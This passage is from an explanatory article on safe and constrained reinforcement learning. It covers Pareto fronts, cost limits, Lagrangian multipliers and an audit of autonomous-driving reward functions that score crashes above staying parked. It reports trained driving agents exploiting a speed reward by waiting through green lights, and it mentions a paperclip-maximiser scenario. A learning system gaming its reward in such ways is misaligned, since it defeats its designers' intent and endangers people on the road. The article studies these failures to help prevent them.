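# Multi-objective and constrained reinforcement learning in safety-critical applications: does separating safety from performance reduce unsafe behaviour?

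## Rewards, costs and how unsafe behaviour is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Engineers have applied it to robots, power systems and the treatment of patients, and AI companies use it to fine-tune chatbots. In many of these settings, a system can cause harm while earning a high score. Research on safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent this, and much of it records safety separately instead of combining it with speed, output or comfort in a single score. Whether this separation reduces unsafe behaviour in practice depends on what it is compared with and how unsafe behaviour is counted.

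### States, actions and policies

At each time step, a driverless vehicle delivering parcels in a town is in some state, which includes its position, speed, battery charge and whatever its sensors detect nearby. It takes an action, such as braking or steering left. The next state depends partly on chance, since a pedestrian may step off the kerb. The designer assigns a reward to each step, for example 10 for delivering a parcel and minus 0.1 for every second on the road. This is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

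The policy, usually written $\pi$, is the rule by which the trained system chooses an action in each state. In simple problems it is a table; in most current work it is a neural network. Training changes the policy so as to raise its expected return:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the ways a journey might go. Averaging matters for safety because many fast deliveries can mask a rare collision.

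When the reward is a scalar, meaning a single number per step, the designer can rank any two policies by their expected return.

### Vector rewards and the Pareto front

A vector reward keeps a separate number for each objective, without adding them together. The vehicle might receive one for parcels and another for near misses. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) is an early treatment for learning systems. In its example, a hungry donkey stands halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, a thief may take the other. The donkey cannot bear to lose either, so it stays where it is and starves. Gábor and colleagues record whether the donkey ate and whether a plate disappeared at each step, then ask how to compare policies. There are four options: minimising thefts subject to a minimum amount of food; maximising a weighted sum of food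 and protected plates; ranking the objectives strictly, so that thefts matter only among policies that keep the donkey alive; or leaving the objectives unweighted and discarding only policies that are worse than another on one objective and no better on the other. Later research has used much the same four options.

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, organised the work that followed and set out the general notation. The expected return becomes a vector,

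$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \mathbf{r}_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

which in words is one expected return for each objective. Two such vectors do not always have an order. They do when one policy Pareto-dominates the other:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for at least one } i$$

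That is, $\pi$ is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Suppose policy A delivers 50 parcels a day with 4 near misses, policy B delivers 40 with 1, and policy C delivers 38 with 3. B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are on the front. Someone still has to decide how many parcels a near miss is worth. Roijers and colleagues argue that people do this better when choosing among actual alternatives than when setting weights for hypothetical trade-offs in advance.

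### Cost limits

Constrained decision processes come from control engineering and operations research, where papers on the subject go back to the 1970s. The standard reference is Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which treats a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and minimises one cost while inequality constraints hold the others within bounds. In the version that reinforcement learning took over, the designer records a cost $c_t$ beside the reward and sets a cost limit $d$:

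$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right] \le d$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most $d$. Roijers and colleagues point out that any policy that exceeds the limit ranks below every policy that meets it, however much reward it collects. With a limit of 2 near misses a day, policy A is excluded even if it delivers 500 parcels.

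Under a constraint, a policy gets no credit for being safer than the limit requires, so one with 42 parcels and 1.9 near misses ranks above policy B. A strict ranking that puts safety first would place B higher. This is one reason why Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat a ranking and a constraint as different problems that generally have different solutions.

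Cost limits can also be combined with vector rewards. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximise several rewards under several cost limits and look for the Pareto front among safe policies only. Deleting the unsafe policies from the ordinary Pareto front is not enough to find the safe one, because the ordinary front can leave out safe policies that belong on it. For example, a careful route may be missing from the ordinary front because a shortcut across a school playground takes less time and energy. Once the cost limit rules out the shortcut, the careful route may be the best one available.

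### Omitted, weighted and separate safety

Designers can treat safety in three ways. With omitted safety, the reward contains nothing about it. With weighted safety, they subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, which *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

$$\tilde{r} = r - \beta c$$

where the coefficient $\beta$, chosen before training, controls the trade-off. If a parcel earns 10 and $\beta$ is 5, then two near misses cancel one delivery. With separate safety, the cost stays a quantity of its own, subject to a limit or to a strict ranking. Many algorithms for cost limits do subtract a weighted cost internally, but they adjust the weight (the multiplier) during training until the policy meets the limit. The designer specifies an acceptable level of harm and leaves the exchange rate to the algorithm.

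The labels in the literature do not match these distinctions. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), on walking robots, uses "constrained RL" for penalty terms in the reward, including penalties with fixed weights. A vector reward does not guarantee that safety stays separate from performance either. Li and colleagues note that when researchers add safety as one more component and then combine the components by preference weights, the safety of the result depends on those weights. This is still weighted safety, so one has to sort studies by what the researchers did with the cost.

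Many studies compare systems that treat safety separately with systems that omit it, and find a large improvement. This comparison changes two things at once, because the constrained system both receives information about safety and keeps it apart from the reward. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) also tests a third case, in which safety is part of the reward. It uses simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode (one attempt at a task from start to finish). The three systems below use the same basic training algorithm, and the figures are averages over ten independent training runs.

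| Task | Omitted safety | Fixed penalty | Cost limit with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid runs under a speed limit | reward 5,376, cost 1,153 | reward 2,221, cost 1.0 | reward 2,443, cost 12.0 |
| Rolling robot pushes a block among hazards | reward 64.5, cost 227.7 | reward 26.9, cost 150.8 | reward 26.6, cost 17.6 |

Cost falls by more than 90 per cent between the outer columns on both tasks, but the middle column suggests that separation helped reduce it only in the block-pushing task. For the humanoid, a plain penalty removed almost all the cost, and the cost limit added about 10 per cent more reward by using some of the permitted cost. In the block-pushing task, the penalty left the cost at six times the limit, while the multiplier method met the limit with the same reward. However, Tomilin and colleagues used a penalty weight of 1.0 on both tasks, and their search over safety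 settings covered five of the constrained methods but not this weight, so a heavier penalty might have closed some of the gap.

*MC-CPO* (2026), on tutoring software, uses a better design that tests the weighted approach fairly. It compares training with safety left out, added to the reward as a weighted penalty, and kept separate from it. The penalty weights come from a small pilot search, and the larger experiments vary them from 0.05 to 5. The paper also gives the theoretical objection to any fixed weight, that a policy that exploits the reward can remain optimal when the ordinary reward outweighs the penalty.

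### Counting unsafe behaviour

The collision rate is the most direct measure of unsafe behaviour, but it depends on the denominator. A vehicle that hardly moves has few collisions per hour but may have many per kilometre.

Simulation studies usually measure unsafe behaviour by total cost per episode. This cost can count unsafe events or increase with their severity. In *CRAX*, the humanoid incurs a fixed cost for each step above the speed limit, whereas a walking robot incurs a higher cost the deeper its foot lands in a hazard zone, so a cost of 20 means different things in the two tasks. The reported measure also differs slightly from the one in the theory, because Tomilin and colleagues define the limit on discounted cost but report undiscounted sums, averaged over 128 test episodes.

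Other results give the percentage of runs or tasks in which the average cost stayed within the limit. This is easy to read but doesn't show how large a violation was. In one *CRAX* navigation task, a method with a cost of 24.9 counts as safe, while one with a cost of 25.1 counts as unsafe, as does the unconstrained system at 100.4.

For a delivery vehicle the most natural question is probably how likely it is to hit anything at all on a trip. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, connect this probability to expected cost by an inequality:

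$$\mathbb{P}(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

The probability that an episode contains a violation is at most the expected number of unsafe steps per episode, because every episode with a violation has at least one unsafe step. If the expected number is at most 0.01, then at most one episode in a hundred contains a violation. However, a high expected number does not imply a high probability of violation. Suppose one vehicle has exactly one unsafe step on every trip, and another has none on 99 trips and 100 on the hundredth. Both average one unsafe step per trip, but the probability of a violation is 100 per cent for the first vehicle and 1 per cent for the second. Once the limit on the expected number is 1 or more, the inequality no longer restricts the probability of a violation. Under a limit of 25, a policy with twenty unsafe steps in every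 episode counts as safe if each unsafe step counts as 1 towards the limit.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between limiting a robot's expected cost and limiting its probability of collision. With a suitably chosen cost, the first limit can imply the second, but the two are not equivalent. Their method can constrain the probability directly.

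Some safety limits must hold every time, so limiting the average is not enough. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. A car that needs 90 per cent of the battery on average, but 110 per cent on a bad day, meets a limit on expected use but sometimes runs out of charge before it arrives. Wachi and colleagues list formulations that require the limit to hold with probability one, over the whole episode or at every step, but experiments seldom use them. Tomilin and colleagues report that limits on expected total cost are the most common choice. Most published safety figures should therefore be read as averages.

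### Violations during training

A finished policy can be safe even if the system broke the cost limit many times during training. Tomilin and colleagues measure these violations as the average excess of cost over the limit throughout training, divided by the limit. With a limit of 25, a value of 0.5 means an average excess of 12.5. On the humanoid speed task, three of the four methods they examined exceeded the limit during training, but all four met it at the end. One of those three, which raises its penalty weight whenever the cost is too high, finished at a cost of 19.3 after an average excess of more than 25.

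Violations during training waste computing time in a simulator but are accidents on a real street, and methods differ in how far they guard against them. Skalse and colleagues claim only that the final policy their algorithms reach is safe. If the starting policy is safe, the method of Mestres and colleagues keeps violations during training within a margin, with high probability. The margin shrinks as the system gathers more trial episodes per update. Li and colleagues offer the strongest guarantee, which is that, with high probability, no policy the system tries will violate the constraints. Their algorithms need to know a safe policy and its costs before learning begins. For a car, they suggest a cautious rule-based controller that keeps to strict speed limits. If no such controller is available, an extended version of the method first searches for a safe policy, with a bounded amount of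 violation during the search.

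## How a single summed reward leads to unsafe behaviour

A designer who adds safety, speed and comfort into one reward can end up with an unsafe policy for three reasons. The reward may lack a term for the harm in question, the term may have the wrong weight, or there may be no weight that selects the policy the designer wants. The designer can fix the first two problems without separating safety from performance, by adding the missing term or correcting the weight. Neither step fixes the third problem, which requires changing the objective itself.

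### Missing safety terms

Training improves only what the reward includes. If the delivery vehicle's reward depends only on parcels and time, with 0.1 deducted per second, squeezing past a pedestrian to save three seconds raises the reward by 0.3, and the near miss does not lower it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe a milder case in which a reward for progress leaves out the passengers' experience and so allows harsh acceleration and jerky driving.

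Reward functions for autonomous driving seldom leave out collisions altogether. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and found collision penalties among the most common reward terms. Their omissions are usually narrower. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the simplest penalty subtracts the same amount for every collision, so a low-speed bump is penalised as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. A near miss loses no reward. Nine of the papers they cite have no term for comfort.

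A summed reward can also include a safety term with too little weight to matter. In the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, the car received 1 point per metre of progress. According to Knox and colleagues, the reward function measured collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1 and weighted it at 0.00002, so the penalty for a total wreck cancelled out only 0.02 millimetres of progress. A crash also ended the trip, so the car lost any reward it would have received on the rest of the route, but this implicit penalty becomes very small as the car nears its destination.

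### An audit of driving rewards

The best evidence on wrong weights comes from an audit by Knox and colleagues of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten of the papers in detail. Only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a trip, so they wrote to the authors for the missing information.

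The audit's simplest test compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. The audit could estimate the total reward of each trip for nine of the ten tasks; the tenth appeared to allow no collisions. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the trip with the crash a higher total than staying parked. The table shows five of the nine.

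| Task in the audited paper | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in simulated towns (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Following turn commands in towns (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Crossing a roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Planning manoeuvres in towns (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Only the last row has the right order. The others are usually wrong because the car gains or loses points at every step but is penalised for a collision only once. On the roundabout, it earns 5 points for speed ten times a second, reaching 625 points by the halfway point, and then loses 10 for the crash. In the manoeuvre-planning task, the car loses points whenever it is below its target speed, so it loses about 6,000 by standing still for six minutes.

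These totals come from the reward formulas, and the audit did not test trained cars. Safe arrival scored higher than a crash under all nine reward functions, so a policy that avoids crashes without losing progress still scores best. The wrong order matters when safe arrival is uncertain, because the car then scores more by setting off, however likely a crash is. One of the seven reward functions that failed was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards hardly apply. The totals also rest on assumptions, such as a 1 km route where a paper gave too little information, and leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Still, most of the differences in score are too large for these details to change the order.

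### How much risk a reward accepts

Two reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash, but they could still be far too lenient. To check this, Knox and colleagues calculated the chance of safe arrival at which driving and staying parked score the same. If $p$ is that chance and $G$ is the total reward of a trip, then

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a successful trip scores 100, a crash −50 and a parked car 0. Then $0 = 100p - 50(1-p)$, which gives $p = 1/3$, or one safe trip for every two crashes. To turn this into a distance, suppose the route is 10 km long and each crash happens halfway. The car then drives

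$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times 10 \text{ km} = (0.5 + 0.5) \times 10 \text{ km} = 10 \text{ km}$$

per crash. Any policy that crashes less often than once every 10 km outscores a parked car. A penalty of 50 beside a bonus of 100 may look severe, but it favours driving that nobody would allow on a public road. (The formula assumes that a high enough chance of success can make up for any crash, which strict rankings of safety above performance reject.)

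For the intersection task in the table, the break-even point was one crash every 0.11 km. The strictest of the nine reward functions, for driving through crowds, had a break-even point of one crash every 1.02 km. (The audit's appendix prints a total of −515.71 for a crash in that task, but the published result fits the −2,342 that the reward formula gives.) By the audit's estimate, even legally drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 travel about 2,000 times the strictest function's break-even distance between police-reported collisions. In the worked example, raising the break-even point to one crash every 2,000 km would require a crash score of about −20,000 instead of −50.

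A penalty this large can teach the car not to drive at all. *DriveMind* (2025) compared several driving rewards and found that those with penalties but no reward for progress led to speeds near zero. Another reward, in which large safety penalties dominated, led to comfortable but often overly cautious driving. Too little weight on progress can even make a car worse at avoiding collisions. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trained a system to control a skidding car, and the system succeeded in 81.8 per cent of trials with the chosen weights. Halving the weight on progress lowered the success rate, apparently because the car needs enough forward progress to complete the manoeuvre.

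Knox and colleagues reply that a penalty that is right for a competent driver can be too heavy for a beginner. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its proper value as driving improves. The rising weight resembles the multiplier in a constrained method, except that the designer fixes its final value in advance.

### Tuning by trial and error

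Knox and colleagues obtained first-hand accounts of how the rewards in eight audited papers were designed. In all eight cases, the researchers started with a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. The resulting weights may suit only the algorithm, training length and roads used during tuning. Comparisons between algorithms then tend to favour that algorithm.

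Poorly chosen weights can also distort comparisons between methods that add safety to the reward and methods that treat it as a separate constraint. If a constrained method outperforms only a summed reward with poorly chosen weights, the improvement may come from better tuning rather than from separating safety from performance.

Changing the weight on safety cannot fix every fault in a tuned reward. In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the reward depended on particular ways of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, as well as on results. This is called reward shaping, and it speeds up learning but can discourage good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

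In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained a driving system called Roach, which rewards the car for matching a target speed. The target is zero at a red light, so a car waiting there receives the full reward for speed. Red lights last longer than green ones in the simulator, and some cars learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one. Most eventually stopped, but they still slowed as they approached green lights. A heavier collision penalty would not have helped, because the fault lay in the speed term.

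### Whether practice has changed

The ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail date from 2017 to 2020. Later reviews suggest that driving rewards still mostly have the same form. Abouelazm and colleagues list 13 papers that simply add up their reward terms, nine that use hand-tuned weights and one that ranks its objectives strictly. This is not an independent sample, since it includes at least five of the ten papers. In a plain sum, the sizes of the terms already act as weights, for example when a collision subtracts 100 and a metre of progress adds 1. Abouelazm and colleagues are therefore not quite right to object that a plain sum gives safety the same weight as progress.

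*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies still use a weighted sum, and that hand-set weights transfer poorly between driving tasks. Delavari and colleagues also find that researchers typically combine several objectives into a single scalar, which hides the trade-offs between them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) makes the same claim, but it relies on the 2024 review and adds no new count.

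It is less clear whether the weights themselves have improved. Abouelazm and colleagues found no general method for validating driving rewards apart from the checks that Knox and colleagues proposed. The later reviews sort rewards by type but do not repeat the crash-test calculation.

The newer reward that Jaeger and colleagues designed to replace Roach's also fails the test. At each step, the car receives the percentage of the route it has just completed. Minor violations, such as speeding, multiply this amount by a factor below 1. A collision ends the trip and subtracts 1 point. A car that drives half the route and crashes scores 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car scores 0. The penalty is deliberately small because, early in training, a larger one would discourage the car from setting off at all.

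Yet the system trained with this reward drove better than two others it was compared with. On a CARLA benchmark that scores route completion and deducts for violations, it scored 64 out of 100, compared with 22 for Roach and 7 for another recent system. So a reward can fail the crash test and still produce comparatively good driving, at least in a simulator where the car can usually find a safe way to finish. The system was still well short of faultless driving, and a rule-based planner with extra information about the test scenarios scored 73.

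### Policies that no weight selects

Suppose a delivery company can choose among three policies. Policy A saves 10 minutes per trip and causes 10 collisions per 1,000 trips. Policy B saves 4 minutes and causes 5 collisions. Policy C leaves the vehicle parked, so it saves no time and causes no collisions. No policy dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. A company that can accept at most 5 collisions per 1,000 trips would choose B.

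Now suppose the designer scores each policy as minutes saved minus $w$ times the number of collisions:

$$S_A = 10 - 10w, \qquad S_B = 4 - 5w, \qquad S_C = 0$$

A beats C when $w$ is below 1 and beats B when $w$ is below 1.2, so A wins for every weight below 1. C beats A when $w$ is above 1 and beats B when $w$ is above 0.8, so C wins for every weight above 1. At exactly 1, A and C tie at 0 and B scores −1. B therefore doesn't win at any weight.

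At a weight of 0.99 the vehicle has 10 collisions per 1,000 trips, and at 1.01 it never leaves the depot. No weight in between gives a better result, even though this looks like a tuning problem to the designer.

On a graph of minutes against collisions, B lies below the straight line from A to C. A weighted sum can select only policies where the Pareto front bulges outwards, so it cannot select B. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the policies it misses as lying in concave regions of the front. If the company could toss a coin between A and C before each trip, it would save 5 minutes on average with the same 5 collisions as B, so B is the best choice only where such mixing is ruled out.

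Summing the objectives causes this difficulty, and other ways of combining them into a single number can avoid it. If the score is minutes minus 0.1 times the square of the number of collisions, A and C score 0 and B scores 1.5, so B is preferred. However, calculating this score requires the collision rate of the whole policy. Standard training algorithms add up rewards one step at a time, so they cannot use it directly.

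### The dispute over scalar reward

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in "Reward is enough" that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Vamplew and colleagues replied that this fails if the reward is a scalar (a single number), which is the kind Silver and colleagues meant. Most of the argument concerns general intelligence, but several of its premises apply equally to narrower systems, such as an autonomous delivery vehicle.

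Silver and colleagues argue that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some of the best trade-offs, such as policy B, and that no scalar can represent a strict ranking of objectives. They are right about rankings when outcomes vary continuously, but with a short list of policies, a large enough weight produces the same order as a strict ranking. At $w = 1{,}000$, the formula above ranks C first, B second and A last, which is the order we would get by ranking safety above performance.

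The two sides also disagree about which problem is the general one. Silver and his co-authors treat learning with several objectives as a special case that a solution to the general problem of maximising one reward will cover. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the single reward is the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one component, so methods for vectors also work for scalars but not the other way round. Vamplew and colleagues are right about the mathematics, but this does not show which kind of system is easier to train, or which behaves more safely after a given amount of training.

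In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward could give rise to knowledge, learning, imitation and the basic use of language. They doubt that it can account for the full complexity of human language, which serves several purposes at once, such as persuading someone while keeping their trust. They also expect a system trained only on one combined reward to adapt badly when priorities change, because it has no record of how its actions affected each objective.

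Supporters of a single scalar reward point out that evolution selects for one thing, reproductive success, and has produced intelligent animals. Vamplew and colleagues reply that animals have separate drives, including hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and that no known signal in the brain combines them all into one reward. They grant that an artificial system trained on a scalar reward might also develop several internal rewards, but they think it is more practical for designers to build these in. This claim is weaker than their title suggests, because it implies that training on a scalar reward is inefficient but could still work.

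Silver and colleagues imagine a system that earns a point for every round pebble it collects and learns to use tools, persuade people and run a company to collect more. They present this as a promising result. Vamplew and colleagues think it closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. Their warning about maximising one narrow goal is reasonable, but a vector reward offers no protection if none of its components measures the harm, so a system rewarded for both pebbles and shells could be just as dangerous.

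Vamplew and colleagues' stronger argument is that keeping a system's objectives separate helps people oversee it. People can see which trade-off led to a bad outcome and may be able to change it without retraining the system. The researchers acknowledge that this would not guarantee control over a system more intelligent than its overseers.

### What scalar rewards can express

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. An objective ranks the available policies from best to worst. Method $X$ is at least as expressive as method $Y$ if it can produce every ranking that $Y$ can, in every environment:

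$$X \succeq Y \iff \mathrm{Ord}_X(E) \supseteq \mathrm{Ord}_Y(E) \ \text{ for every environment } E$$

Here $\mathrm{Ord}_X(E)$ is the set of policy rankings that $X$ can produce in environment $E$. Subramani and colleagues compare whole rankings, not only the best policy, because training often stops before reaching it. The analysis covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies that apply the same rule at every step.

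The usual objective, a discounted sum of scalar rewards, cannot express every task. In the standard setting, the reward for a step depends only on the latest state, action and next state, so a third sharp braking cannot carry a larger penalty than the first unless the state includes a count. Reward machines address this by dividing a task into stages, each with its own reward. Designers can instead write the goal as a formula in linear temporal logic, such as "never enter the playground", and score each policy by the probability that it satisfies the formula.

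None of the 17 methods is both more expressive than all the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques. Reward machines and temporal logic can each express some task that the other cannot. The most expressive methods can express every task that the methods below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can optimise them in general.

These results support one of the claims made by Vamplew and colleagues, that a sum of step-by-step rewards cannot represent every reasonable goal. The limits concern how a designer computes a policy's final score, and they do not show that the score must be a vector. Temporal logic also gives each policy a single number, the probability of satisfying the formula.

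### The case for a weighted sum

A weighted sum with the right terms and weights is a coherent objective. It gives up a little of one goal for a larger gain in another, as the designer wants, and does not have to compromise safety unacceptably. Knox and colleagues consider a car whose reward counts both fuel costs and collisions. In principle, the fuel term could make the car less likely to accelerate out of danger. With correct weights, however, the benefit of avoiding a collision would far outweigh the cost of the fuel, so the fuel term would have almost no effect on the number of collisions.

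The hard part is finding the correct weights, but designers don't have to rely on trial and error alone. One suggestion in the audit is to express every outcome in money, so that the terms share a unit. Governments do this for fatal risks. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes it worth $11.60 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death. Some outcomes would still be hard to price, such as passengers' fear when a car brakes late.

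Keeping the objectives apart during training only postpones the choice of how to weigh them, and Knox and colleagues note that most of their checks still apply when that choice is made. Setting a limit of 5 collisions per 1,000 trips also requires a judgement about acceptable harm, although many people may find such a limit easier to state than a penalty per collision.

Weighted sums can also work well in practice, as the fixed penalty did for the running humanoid. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a study of driving rewards, describes giving progress enough weight in a sum and shaping it with other terms as "both common and effective". Its own reward puts all terms on the same scale and gives higher-priority objectives larger weights.

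It is unclear how far retuning the weights can fix a bad reward. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used a language model to write reward functions for a racing game, then retuned the weights of two that had performed poorly, without changing their terms. The new weights improved results in one case but were not enough in the other. With different weights, almost all the generated rewards, including poor ones, could closely match a good reward, so a close match did not guarantee successful training.

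## Setting a limit on expected harm

A company that accepts at most 5 collisions per 1,000 trips can set that figure as a cost limit and have the training algorithm find the fastest driving that stays within it. Most algorithms for this problem use a multiplier, a weight on cost that changes during training.

### The multiplier method

The method combines reward and cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

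$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $J_R$ is the policy's expected total reward, $J_C$ its expected total cost, $d$ the cost limit and $\lambda \ge 0$ the multiplier. Training changes the policy to raise this expression and changes $\lambda$ to lower it. So $\lambda$ rises when the expected cost is above the limit, because a larger $\lambda$ then lowers the expression, and falls when the cost is below the limit.

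Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, set out an algorithm for neural networks that reduces to the standard method when its one extra term is switched off. Each round then has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the average total cost, and how much each action raised or lowered later reward and later cost.
3. Improve the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, keeping $\lambda$ fixed.
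4. Update the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$.

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the multiplier moves. The maximum with zero stops it from becoming negative, which would reward harm.

Suppose the limit is 5 collisions per 1,000 trips, the reward is the average minutes saved per trip, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ starts at 0. Four rounds might go as follows.

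| Round | Collisions measured | Excess over limit | λ while the policy improves | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | +4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 10 | +5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 7 | +2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

In round 1 collisions carry no weight, so the vehicle learns to drive faster and crashes more often. The weight then rises until the vehicle is slightly safer than the limit requires, and in round 4 the weight starts to fall. If the process settles with the weight $\lambda$ above zero, the cost equals the limit. The designer chose the limit of 5 but did not have to choose the weight of 1.0.

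Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a fixed penalty is the special case of this method in which $\eta = 0$, so the multiplier stays at its starting value.

### Mixing a dangerous policy with a parked vehicle

The vehicle in the table becomes a little safer each time the weight rises. The three delivery policies from the previous section leave no room for such gradual changes. Policy A saves 10 minutes with 10 collisions per 1,000 trips, B saves 4 minutes with 5 collisions, and C leaves the vehicle parked. With a limit of 5, their Lagrangian values are

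$$\mathcal{L}_A = 10 - 5\lambda, \qquad \mathcal{L}_B = 4, \qquad \mathcal{L}_C = 5\lambda$$

If $\lambda$ starts at 0.1 with a step size of 0.04, and training finds the best policy in every round, A has the highest value at first. It exceeds the limit by 5, so each round adds 0.2 to the multiplier, which rises through 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to 1.1. C then has the highest value, and because it has no collisions, the multiplier drops back to 0.9. From then on, training alternates between A and C. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1, and if the steps keep shrinking, it settles there. Training never selects B, because at $\lambda = 1$ B has a value of 4 while A and C both have 5.

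As the previous section showed, an even mix of A and C has as many collisions as B but saves 5 minutes per trip instead of 4. If only averages matter, the mix is better, and the multiplier method led to it.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that this holds in general in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. For any $\lambda$, the highest Lagrangian value is at least as large as the best reward available within the limit, because the cost term never lowers the value of a policy that meets the limit. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimises this upper bound. In the example, the largest of $10 - 5\lambda$, 4 and $5\lambda$ reaches its minimum of 5 at $\lambda = 1$. The mix of A and C also achieves 5, so the duality gap, the difference between the bound and the best achievable reward, is zero. If the company had to use only one of the three policies,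 the best reward would be 4 and the gap would be 1 minute.

The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that keeps every cost strictly below its limit, as the parked vehicle does here. The proof uses the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a single policy whose shares lie halfway between theirs, so its reward and cost lie halfway too. A graph of the best reward against the limit therefore has no dips like the one that prevented a weighted sum from selecting B. The single policy doesn't have to toss a coin before each trip, but it may have to choose actions at random in some states.

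Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that a good enough network can make the resulting loss as small as one likes, although errors accumulate over time. If the network's action probabilities are off by a total of at most $\varepsilon$ in any state, the shares of time it spends on each state and action are off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.001 can grow to 0.1.

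The average collision rate is within the limit, but on half its trips the vehicle follows policy A, which has twice the permitted rate and which the company would reject on its own. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) criticises average limits more generally because an optimal policy may combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time.

The gap can also reappear when the designer does not know exactly how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range, and the limit must hold in the worst case. The gap is above zero in this example but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

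### Faster corrections and other methods

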